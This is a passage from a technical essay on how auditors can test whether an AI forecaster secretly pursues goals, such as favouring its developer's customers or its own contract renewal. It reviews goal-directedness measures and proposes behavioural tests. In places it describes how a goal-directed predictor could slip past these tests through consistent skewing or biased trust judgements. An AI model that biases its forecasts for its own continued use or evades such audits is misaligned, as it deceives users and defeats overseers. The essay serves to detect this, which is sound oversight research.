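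The unbiased device is also a weak alternative to compare with the agent explanation. A goal-free device with a fixed 0.8 chance of leaning towards E gives the sequence a probability of about 4.5 × 10^−5, which favours it over the agent explanation by about 2.4 to 1. But 0.8 is exactly the share the auditor observed, and a developer who suggests that figure after seeing the answers makes the same mistake as an auditor who picks E after seeing them.

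A fairer comparison would average over every possible device bias from 0 to 1. The data then have a probability of 1/101,745 under the device explanation, and the agent with 0.9 reliability wins by about 1.9 to 1. If the agent's reliability is also unknown, the formulas of Orseau and colleagues give the same probability for the agent, and the two explanations tie.

| Agent explanation | Device explanation | Odds, agent to device |
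|---|---|---|
| Wants E, 0.9 reliable | No bias | 19 to 1 |
| Wants one of 100 outcomes | No bias | 1.2 to 1 |
| Wants E, 0.9 reliable | Fixed bias of 0.8 | 1 to 2.4 |
| Wants E, 0.9 reliable | Unknown bias | 1.9 to 1 |
| Wants E, unknown reliability | Unknown bias | 1 to 1 |

The same formula also gives 1/101,745 to an agent that wants E *not* to happen, because it allows for agents that usually pick the wrong answer. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation again. The auditor can rule it out by assuming that any agent worth worrying about gets what it wants more than half the time. This assumption is modest, but it has to come from outside the data.

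All these odds assume that the 20 answers are independent. Suppose instead that the questions come in five groups of four, and the answers in each group always lean the same way because they depend on the same underlying belief. The auditor then has only five independent results, four of them in favour of E, and the odds drop from 19 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1. The reference forecasts can also skew the result. If they came from a panel that underrates the company, a neutral predictor would appear to favour the company.

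### Separating a goal from a bias

If an agent and a biased device would explain the answers equally well, asking different kinds of questions might distinguish them, but asking more of the same kind will not. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* calls the relevant idea the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers all those cases and only those. "It wants food" does cover them, which is a good reason to say it. One simple mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds little.

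An auditor can start by varying which direction favours E. In ten of the 20 questions, a higher number is good for the company ("Will it win the contract?"), and in the other ten, a lower number is good ("Will it lose its licence?"). Suppose eight answers in each group lean in the company's favour. These answers are about 1,700 times more likely to come from the agent with 0.9 reliability than from a device that gives high numbers 80 per cent of the time.

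This only rules out a bias towards high or low numbers, not one towards a particular outcome, like that of the double-weighted disease classifier. So the auditor should also vary the subject. Suppose the 20 questions include five each on lawsuits, security incidents, staff departures and sales, and four of the five answers on each subject favour the company. A device with a separate unknown bias for each subject would give these answers with probability (1/30)^4, or 1/810,000. For the agent of unknown reliability, the probability is still 1/101,745, because one goal covers all four subjects. The answers are therefore about 8 times as likely under the agent explanation.

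A stubborn developer could reply by proposing a device whose only rule is to favour this company on every subject. That explanation would again do as well as the agent explanation. But the remaining disagreement would be mostly about words, because the developer would have conceded that the predictor's answers favour one company on every subject, which is what the auditor set out to check.

The lean could still come from flattering articles in the training data, as with the classifier trained on a bad sample, rather than from a goal. An auditor should be able to tell which by looking at cases where leaning no longer helps the company. A system pursuing the company's success would have no reason to keep leaning in those cases, but one that learned from flattering articles would lean as before. A later section describes tests of this kind.

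The con artist from the previous section could cause a false alarm here too. "This text aims to get the victim's money" will explain the text better than any simple mechanical explanation, but the goal belongs to the predicted agent, the con artist whose behaviour the predictor is describing. Whenever the answers contain somebody else's words or decisions, the auditor should list a predicted agent's goal as a separate explanation.

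### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can. Their main target on the behavioural side is a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which the next section explains, but they direct their objections at related definitions as well. Most of their cases involve a mouse in a grid that may or may not want cheese:

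- *No cheese*: the grid contains no cheese, so every route is as good as any other. Wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese in the best possible way.
- *The stone*: a stone replaces the mouse. It cannot move, so again there is no difference between its best behaviour and random behaviour.
- *The black hole*: a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

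Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a proof by the measure's inventors may resolve the stone example. The proof shows that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. They think the black hole example is harder to resolve, because whether the mouse "affects" the outcome depends on how someone chooses to model the situation.

These cases do little to undermine a comparison between declared rival explanations. If every move serves the goal equally well, a rational mouse has no reason to prefer any of them, so the agent explanation predicts the moves no better than the hypothesis of a device that moves at random. The odds stay at 1 to 1, and the auditor should report that the test gave no evidence either way.

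An auditor could ask a predictor 10,000 questions about the weather on Mars and find no sign that it favours its developer, because none of the answers could have helped the developer. Somebody might then present that result as a pass. The auditor can guard against this by putting the same questions to a reference system that is known to favour the developer. If that system also passes, the questions are no use for detecting favouritism.

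Deciding how broad a goal to attribute is a more serious problem. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Similarly, a predictor that plays down risks at its developer's customers might favour all customers, only customers who pay, or the developer's revenue. If every customer in the test pays, all these goals would lead to the same answers, so collecting more answers won't change how likely each goal is relative to the others.

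The auditor can still fail the predictor, since each version of the goal beats the devices by the same margin. But the versions imply different behaviour outside the test. A predictor that protects revenue might exaggerate the risks at a company that has just cancelled its contract, while one that favours all past and present customers would not. The auditor can add questions about former customers to tell these two apart, but the questions will always miss some finer distinctions. Granularity therefore limits what an auditor can say about *which* goal a system has and how it will behave outside the test.

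Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. Each mouse's best move now depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Forecasts have the same problem when people react to them and the predictor takes those reactions into account. With staged access, an auditor could avoid this problem by withholding the forecasts from anyone who might act on them. That makes the calculation manageable, but it excludes the conditions a deployed predictor would work in.

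Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, not an underlying property of the system. The 20 questions support this conclusion, because the odds went from 19:1 to 1:1 without any answer changing. Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions clearly and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

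Within those limits, an auditor can still report a result such as "On these 20 questions, the goal we named beat these devices by 8 to 1," which anyone with the answers and the lists can recalculate. The result is objective in Dennett's sense, because the auditor is free to choose which explanations to compare but can't choose how well they succeed. The auditor cannot, however, conclude without qualification that a system has or lacks goals.

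The auditor could list the goals and the developer the devices, and both could deposit their lists with a third party before the test. Letting the developer choose the devices makes it harder for the developer to complain later that the auditor left out an innocent explanation. The auditor would need only query access and reliable reference forecasts. A neutral predictor trained on consistently slanted data could still fail. A predictor with a goal could wrongly pass if that goal was not on the list of goals, or if it affected only a few kinds of question and the auditor asked none of them.

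## Measuring how far a goal explains the outputs

With enough questions, even a faint lean towards one company will produce overwhelming odds in favour of an agent explanation, so the auditor also needs to know how strong the lean is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which starts from Dennett's intentional stance.

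### Calculating the score

A mouse sits in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. How well does wanting cheese explain its movements?

The calculation starts with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Here the mouse gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.

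The next step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. A clumsy mouse might want cheese as much as a skilful one, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that a mouse could achieve. For each of these levels, they find the policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) that is as random as possible while still reaching that level. This is the least committal choice, because it assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

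π_β(a | s) = exp(β·U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′, s)),

where U(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably.

Finally, the auditor checks how well these policies predict the mouse's actual choices, compared with guessing uniformly among the n available actions:

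MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)].

If the mouse makes several decisions in a row, the terms for all of them are added. Natural logarithms give a score in nats, a unit of information.

For the 80 per cent mouse, the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because that makes the policy choose the cheese exactly 80 per cent of the time. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Uniform guessing gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

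The score can be read directly as evidence. In the previous section's example, 16 of a predictor's 20 answers leaned towards a company. Each answer contributes an average of 0.19 nats, about 3.9 in total, so the answers are about 47 times more likely under the goal than under coin tosses. But they are just as likely under the goal-free device with a fixed 0.8 bias, and MEG cannot distinguish the goal from the device because it compares the goal only with chance.

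A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they mention that one could make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. An auditor who has named a favoured outcome should do this. Choosing the best β after seeing the answers also inflates the score slightly. A fair coin would score about half a nat in total over a long run of questions, so the auditor should check what simulated coin tosses score before treating a small score as evidence of a goal.

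### When nobody knows the goal

An auditor may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. For example, MacDermott and colleagues describe a content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, the auditor chooses a class of utility functions and takes the highest score that any of them achieves. The class can include every possible utility function over some variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Many of these functions are equivalent, because multiplying a utility function by a constant or adding a number to it leaves the score unchanged. With only two outcomes, the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or be indifferent.

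The score depends heavily on which variables the goal is defined over. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would reveal little. An auditor should define goals over what happens after the system gives its answer.

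However, an auditor doesn't need to look far into the future. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through some intermediate event, it will score at least as high for the intermediate event as for the distant outcome. For example, if a predictor could help a company win a contract only by changing what the buyer's committee believes, an auditor could study the committee's beliefs instead of waiting for the contract.

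For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with a value of β, computes the corresponding policy and compares its average utility with the system's. The algorithm raises β if the system does better and lowers β if the system does worse, until it converges on the best value. When the goal is unknown, a small neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together. This search may not find the best values, so its result is only a lower bound.

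They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row, a goal in the top right corner and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version:

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
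| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a large goal is easier, so it gives less evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score with the goal unknown stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and the hypothesis that it wants those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search could in principle have come close to the true reward's score of 37.8, but its best score averaged only 34.3.

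In the other experiment, the agent sometimes moved at random. When 10 per cent of its moves were random, the score for the true reward was only 2.4, and at 50 per cent it was 0.20. Even if the two experiments are not strictly comparable, 2.4 seems very low for an agent that follows the best policy nine times out of ten. The likely reason is that MEG is based on the assumption that a competent agent avoids serious mistakes, such as stepping off the cliff, while this agent made minor and serious mistakes equally often. A predictor that pursued a goal but gave somewhat noisy answers might wrongly pass as goal-free for the same reason.

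### Scoring a forecaster

Suppose a weather service can state one of nine probabilities, from 10 to 90 per cent, and always picks the one with the lowest expected log loss. Under the utility function "be accurate", it always makes the best choice, so it gets the maximum score of ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The auditor therefore has to limit the criterion to utilities over outcomes in the world, such as whether a picnic goes ahead.

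Even then, an honest forecaster can fail. Suppose the service announces only "rain likely" or "rain unlikely" and is always right. If 80 per cent of days are dry and people hold picnics whenever they hear "rain unlikely", the service scores 0.19 nats for wanting picnics, even though it only reports the weather. It gets this score because its answers are compared with a uniform choice between the two announcements, which is the wrong baseline for a forecaster. The auditor can solve this by comparing each answer with a reference forecast, as in the 20 questions, and scoring only the direction of any difference. An honest service would differ in each direction about equally often and score close to zero.

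To compute a score, the auditor has to supply three things:

- *A causal model* of who receives the answers and what they do as a result. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect, so if the auditor's model leaves out the route by which a forecast influences a contract, the predictor passes by construction. An auditor with query access has to guess at these routes, while one with staged access can release some forecasts, withhold others and measure the difference.
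- *Candidate utilities*, which the auditor should write down before the test.
- *Output probabilities*, meaning how often the system gives each possible answer in each situation. These are easy to confuse with the probabilities in the answers. A predictor that answers "0.05" every time it hears a question has an output probability of 1 for that answer. If the predictor never varies its answers, the auditor has to count how often it leans each way across many similar questions.

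An auditor can do all of this without the weights. Scores are comparable only between tests with the same set of possible answers. A predictor that can give 128 different answers could score up to 4.85 nats, but at most 0.69 nats if the auditor recorded only which way each answer leaned.

MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a system may still be goal-directed when that evidence is lacking. They also point out that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest that looking inside the network could help. A later section covers this approach, including a 2026 grid-world study.

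### Ability and effort

A low score can mean that a system doesn't care about a goal or that it isn't good at achieving it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

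A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than it would by acting at random.

The tasks involve stacking blocks that are 5 to 10 centimetres high. In the simplest task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder making 10,000 towers, who estimates heights with errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

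Two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 centimetres. If the simulated builder averaged 16.8 and the model averaged 16.2, the model would score 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. (These two averages are invented for illustration.)

The other tasks are harder. In one, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks between two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible. In another, it also has to build the towers while random actions replace a fifth of its own and excerpts from Wikipedia interrupt it. The last task combines measuring, planning and building.

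Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that were in use in spring 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

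The calculation assumes that a model understands how the parts of a task fit together and that small tasks take less motivation than large ones. Everitt and colleagues also measure only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions, not any goal of its own. A predictor's instructed goal is accuracy, and a high score for pursuing it is not a concern.

An auditor could still use the same idea to look for a hidden goal, by checking whether a predictor stops using its abilities when accuracy would hurt somebody. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 that a firm's server has a known flaw, 0.4 that someone will break in if it does, and 0.02 that someone will break in if it doesn't. When asked directly whether someone will break in, it should give a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21. If its direct answers match such calculations for most firms but are half the calculated value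 for the developer's customers, the predictor is failing to use information it has in exactly the cases where that failure benefits the developer.

This test needs only query access, and the auditor doesn't have to wait to see which firms are broken into. It should always include similar firms that are not customers, because an honest predictor may also give inconsistent answers when it responds without working through the steps. A predictor that skewed its answers about flaws and break-ins as well as its direct answer would wrongly pass.

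Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach might handle some of their difficult cases, such as the stone that cannot move. The stone's best possible result equals its random result, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the auditor can see there is nothing to measure.

### What observed behaviour leaves open

A score describes only the situations in the test. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how little such observations may reveal about new situations. Their main results apply even when the observer knows that the system is an agent and what its utility function is, and the agent has accurate beliefs about what its decisions do in the setting where it is observed.

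Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty per cent of patients have a certain blood-pressure condition, and among them A always works while B works half the time. The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient takes a second drug that produces this condition. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent of patients respond when a drug gives them the condition, so the AI may have any belief about it. Patients who would have had the condition anyway give A an advantage of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the rest could add or subtract up to 0.6. Depending on the AI's belief, A's total advantage could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though A looks like the obvious choice.

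Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that learns that conditions have changed, but not how. In that case, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the AI did in the past. Observing the AI in several settings helps, because each one eliminates some of the beliefs the AI might have.

An auditor of a predictor knows less than this observer, because the auditor does not know the utility function and is trying to discover it. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal. If nothing is known about how the stand-in relates to that goal, past behaviour puts no limit on what the AI will prefer in the new setting. Suppose instead that the stand-in matches the intended goal at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient is healthy. The possible disadvantage of A then grows from 0.4 to 0.64, and that of B from 0.8 to 0.82, so the ranges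 are wide but still informative.

The theorems apply to agents, so they give no reason to think that a predictor with a low score is secretly an agent. They do show why a score from questions about security incidents can't certify the same predictor for use as a guardrail on laboratory robots. An auditor should test in settings as close as possible to the planned use and name those settings in the verdict.

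### Goals that belong to somebody else

A language model that continues a con artist's letter could score high on MEG for the goal of getting the victim's money, although that goal belongs to the con artist. Mistaking a predicted agent's goals for the predictor's own is probably the main source of false alarms in this kind of test, because a good predictor of people has to predict schemers too.

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model that has learned to predict text can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote a document, and use them to predict the next words. These inferred goals can therefore change completely from one document to the next.

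*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing characters, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who thinks of an object has to stick with it. A chatbot that generates its final answer again may reveal a different object that also fits everything it said before, because it had never settled on one. An auditor can likewise ask for the same answer many times. If the apparent goal changes between samples, it probably isn't a stable goal of the system. Consistent answers don't prove that the system has the goal, since a stable character can also produce them.

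Shanahan has elsewhere cautioned against using words such as "believes" and "intends" for AI systems. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) mention this warning and offer a definition of intention that an observer can test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with a different action that was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

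To apply the test to the con artist's letter, the auditor adds a line saying that the victim has already paid. If the new letter stops asking for money, the text depends on the con artist's goal, as it should in an accurate prediction. This result gives no information about the predictor's own goals. To test those, the auditor would have to guarantee an outcome that the predictor might want, as in the tests in the next section.

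Bengio and colleagues rely on the same distinction between predicting an agent and being one, but their predictor can still predict agents. They argue that anyone could in principle recover ordinary text prediction from it by asking for the probability that a document continues with each possible word. A scaffold that did this repeatedly would produce the con artist's letter. An auditor who tested that scaffold might fail the predictor even though its answers about what con artists write are honest.

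### Asking a model what it wants

An apparently simpler method is to ask a system for its preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) presented language models with pairs of outcomes, asked which they preferred and fitted a utility function to the choices. It found that larger models made more consistent choices, and concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

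Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are sceptical of such methods. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they found that the preferences leading models express can change a lot with the format of the question. A question that allows only "A" or "B" can also make an indifferent model appear to have a preference, because it has to choose one.

Even perfectly consistent choices would be weak evidence of a goal in the sense that matters here. Choosing "A" on a questionnaire does not bring A about, so on MacDermott and colleagues' definition the model's directedness towards the real outcome is zero, and its directedness towards the letter "A" is not very interesting. The choices may also reflect the helpful assistant that the model was trained to play. The fitted utility function is still useful for finding candidate goals, because an auditor can test whether the model's forecasts lean towards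 whatever the function appears to favour.

The method barely applies to LawZero's predictor. The predictor accepts only statements that can be true or false, so it would not accept "Red is the best color", an example from Bengio and colleagues. The auditor would have to ask about a statement such as "Alice prefers red" instead, and the answer would be a forecast about Alice.

### Changing one thing at a time

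An auditor with query access can separate a predictor's lean from a speaker's lean by changing the speaker and keeping everything else the same. Suppose the auditor has a system complete three forecasts of the same security incident at a customer. One comes from the customer's press officer, one from an independent analyst and one from a rival firm. Past records show what such people typically say:

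| Speaker | What such speakers typically say | A system with a lean of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Press officer | 8% | 4% |
| Independent analyst | 20% | 11% |
| Rival firm | 40% | 25% |

A system that reproduced the middle column would be predicting what three people with different interests would say. Its answers lean towards the customer when the press officer speaks and against the customer when the rival does. In the right-hand column, the odds of an incident are half what they should be in every row. Because this lean is the same for every speaker, the speakers' goals can't explain it. The auditor should include "an AI system" among the speakers, because the training data contain many stories about scheming AIs, and a system may write like a scheming AI whenever it treats the speaker as one.

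LawZero's predictor allows a more precise comparison because contextualization separates "X is true" from "S said X". Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this separation with minimal pairs, which are questions that differ in only one respect. They intend the tests to check whether the predictor interprets its questions correctly, and they don't report any results. The same pairs also help identify whose goal an answer reflects.

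For example, let X be the statement that a customer had a security incident last quarter, and suppose that the evidence supports a probability of 0.20. The press officer would deny an incident 95 per cent of the time if there had been none, and 90 per cent of the time if there had been one. An honest predictor should then give these answers:

- The probability that the incident happened is 0.20.
- The probability that the press officer denies it is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.94.
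- The probability that it happened, given that the press officer denies it, is 0.18/0.94, or about 0.19.

The denial hardly changes the probability of the incident, because the press officer would probably have issued it either way. A predictor that treated the denial as a fact would give the incident a probability of about 0.06 even before hearing from the press officer. It would adopt the press officer's bias without having any goal of its own. LawZero hopes to prevent this by requiring the predictor to consider separately whether a claim is true whenever it explains why somebody made it.

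Bengio and colleagues list other pairs of statements to compare. If the auditor rephrases or translates a statement, its probability should stay the same. Contradictory statements should not both get high probabilities, and a statement should never be more probable than something that follows from it. If a bias disappears when the auditor translates the question into French, it is more likely to be a quirk of wording than a goal. The auditor can also test "X is true" on subjects where the training data consist mostly of people's claims. Bengio and colleagues see a risk that the predictor won't generalise correctly on these subjects, so this is where it is most likely to repeat what people say.

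Most of these checks need no reference forecasts, because they test whether the predictor's answers agree with one another. But the speaker test needs a record of what such speakers usually say. Neither kind of check distinguishes a goal from one-sided training data, so a neutral predictor can still fail.

A predictor with a goal could also pass if it biased its judgements of who is trustworthy. For example, it might protect a customer by treating all of that customer's whistleblowers as unreliable. Its answers about the whistleblowers would then be consistent with its answers about the incidents, and to detect the bias the auditor would need to find out how often such whistleblowers had turned out to be right.

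## Testing whether the system adapts when its outputs have different effects

When more questions can't distinguish a goal from a fixed bias, an auditor can change the effects of the answers. If a high risk estimate started to benefit a customer, a predictor that was trying to protect that customer would have a reason to raise its estimates, while one with a fixed bias would keep the same bias.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the method of Orseau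 and colleagues could mistake the rock for an agent, because that method considers only what a system actually does.

### Finding an agent by experiment

In one of their examples, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It steers left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time.

The example has three ordinary variables: the direction the mouse chooses, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each one a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism is the mouse's decision rule for the choice, how slippery the floor is for the mouse's position, and how often the cheese is on each side for getting the cheese.

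An experimenter can change these mechanisms and work out what the mouse should do:

| Chance of ending up where it steers | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it steers right | Chance of cheese if it steers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

Moving the cheese reverses the mouse's best choice, and so does making the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. Doing both leaves the best choice unchanged, so the procedure varies one mechanism at a time and holds the others fixed. If changing one mechanism changes another, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. For a mouse that knows about the changes, the experimenter draws arrows from both the floor and the cheese to its decision rule.

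The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. Suppose cheese arrives at random, regardless of the mouse's position. The mouse then has no reason to respond to how slippery the floor is, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Its response to the cheese itself doesn't depend on any further effect. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it remains when the variable at its source can't affect anything else, but disappears when the mouse's choice can't affect anything. Their procedure labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a goal if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism.

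They prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions:

- Agents respond optimally to every change.
- Agents don't switch between equally good options for no reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
- The experimenter can impose any rule on any variable.
- Each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to a single agent, which rules out two agents with the same goal.

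Under weaker conditions the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also raise false alarms.

The system must also be able to respond to the change. The mouse could learn about the floor over many trials, but a thermostat can't learn that somebody has replaced the heater with a cooler. By this definition the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the training process in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes. They emphasize that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

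As MacDermott and colleagues point out, somebody has to label the variables as ordinary or mechanism by hand, and the procedure returns only a yes or a no. Ryan Carey extends the first complaint in a comment on the forum version of the paper, zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), asking whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, replies that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, and that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts. Labeling is less of a problem for a predictor, because the auditor can define the policy as the rule that turns questions into answers.

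### Why an honest forecaster looks like an agent

Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing this month if nobody sees the forecast. If its depositors will see the forecast, some of them may withdraw their money, and the chance might rise to 8 per cent. An honest predictor that takes this into account should change its answer from 0.05 to 0.08. It has adapted to a change in the effects of its output, so a simple reading of the definition classes it as an agent. (The next section deals with forecasts that alter their own subject.)

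Kenton and colleagues give a similar example. A component called a critic estimates the reward each possible action will bring, and another called an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. The critic's only objective is accuracy, but the procedure still classes it as an agent because its estimates change when actions have different effects on the world.

The procedure does identify the critic's goal as accuracy, which is not the kind of goal that LawZero says its predictor lacks. To show that the bank forecaster's goal is also accuracy, an auditor would have to retrain it with a different scoring rule that breaks the link between the bank's fate and the accuracy score, then see whether the forecasts still responded to the depositors. It is much easier to choose an effect that leaves the correct answer unchanged.

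### Tying the answer to an unrelated outcome

The following design is derived from Kenton and colleagues' definition, and nobody seems to have published a trial of it on a forecaster. The auditor asks about an event, A, and says that the answer will affect an unrelated matter, B. The probability of A is the same whatever the answer does to B, so an honest answer must not depend on that effect.

For example, let A be the statement that more than 5 millimetres of rain fell at a certain weather station on a certain day last year, according to records that the predictor has never seen. Let B be a customer's decision to renew its contract for the predictor. The auditor can describe the effect in three ways:

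- *No effect*: the customer will renew with a probability of one half, whatever the answer is.
- *Upward*: the customer will renew with a probability equal to the answer.
- *Downward*: the customer will renew with a probability equal to one minus the answer.

A pair consists of the no-effect version and one of the other two. Half the pairs use the upward version and half the downward one. The auditor measures how far the answer moves in the direction that helps renewal, and averages this over all the pairs. Three predictors that would all give a probability of 0.30 without any effect might answer like this:

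| Predictor | No effect | Upward | Downward | Average shift towards renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Unsettled by any talk of consequences | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Favours renewal | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Without the downward version, the second and third predictors would look the same.

The renewal rule uses a probability because a threshold would often give the predictor nothing to gain. If the customer renewed only when the answer was above 0.5, a predictor whose estimate was 0.30 would have to distort its answer by more than 0.20 to affect renewal. Under the upward rule, every extra percentage point in the answer adds a percentage point to the chance of renewal.

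The full test goes as follows:

1. *Choose the A questions.* Events that have already happened are safest, because no forecast can change them. Bengio and colleagues have a related requirement: telling the predictor which answer the system will release may change its estimates about the future, but not about the past. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 are best, since a shift of 0.02 is a much larger change in log-odds for a rare event.
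2. *Choose the B outcomes.* These should be things a system might want, such as its own continued use, more computing power for its successor, or a high rating from a user. The auditor should add one that it has no obvious reason to want, such as a park bench being painted green.
3. *Assign them at random.* A coin decides which B goes with which A, and whether the effect is upward or downward. The question mentions the coin, so that the predictor has no reason to treat the rule as a clue about the rain.
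4. *Check that A and B are independent.* The auditor looks for a link in past records and asks the predictor for the probability of A if B happens and if it doesn't. These two answers should match.
5. *Ask the bare predictor*, with each question in a separate session and in random order. LawZero's scaffold is supposed to respond to the effects of releasing an answer, so testing through it could cause a false alarm.

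The independence check matters because an honest predictor will fail the test if A and B are linked. For instance, if A were a security incident at the same customer, the customer's plans to renew would be evidence about A. The predictor's own answers in step 4 aren't enough to establish independence, because a predictor with a goal might misreport the link too.

The green bench helps identify a different false alarm. A language model may treat "the bench will be green if the answer is high" as a hint to give a high answer, or it may predict what a bribed forecaster would write. If a model shifts its answers about as much for the bench as for its own contract, that suggests it is doing one of these things rather than choosing answers to stay in use.

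If the answers do shift towards renewal, the auditor can apply Ward and colleagues' definition of intention by guaranteeing the outcome. The auditor rewrites the question to state that the customer will renew even if the draw goes against renewal. A predictor that was aiming only at renewal now has no reason to shift its answer. The test is harder to interpret if the predictor has several reasons. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax. She wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone, so guaranteeing just one of the benefits wouldn't show why she gives. Likewise, if the shift shrinks but doesn't disappear, the predictor may have another reason for it.

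An auditor can also use reversed effects to investigate a bias that an earlier test found. Suppose a predictor understates the risk of security incidents at its developer's customers. The auditor repeats the questions but says that the answers will go only to a grant-maker, which will give more money to customers with higher risk estimates once the forecast period has ended. A predictor that pursues the customers' interests should now overstate the risk, while one that learned its bias from flattering articles should still understate it.

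### How many pairs it takes

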